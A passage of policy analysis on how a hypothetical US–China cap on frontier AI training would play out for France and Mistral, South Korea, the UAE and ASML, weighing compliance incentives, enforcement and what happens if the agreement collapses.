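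France would be the hardest of the three American partners to dissuade. In 1956 the United States and the Soviet Union both pressed Britain and France to withdraw their troops from the Suez Canal. France complied, then put more effort into building a bomb. It did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the superpowers had largely written, until 1992. A joint demand would probably keep Mistral below the limit for a time, because the company would have nowhere else to buy chips, but it might also lead European governments to fund their own chip production.

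If the two powers accepted the same limit, South Korea could comply without falling further behind, and the UAE would lose less by limiting its data centres to existing models. If they went on training larger models, they would be asking the other four governments to accept a permanent gap. South Korea's memory chips and ASML's machines would then be valuable to both powers, and the countries that control them would have a reason to bargain together. Each would still fear losing American protection, so the group might not last long.

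A shared limit would also depend on the United States and China, which distrust each other. Each would have a reason to watch the other's partners for cheating, which should help enforcement. But if the agreement collapsed, both could resume training at once with the companies and chips they had kept, while South Korea might have broken up its teams years earlier. A clause releasing every member on the same day would restore South Korea's right to train a frontier model, but it would still have to find the researchers and chips.
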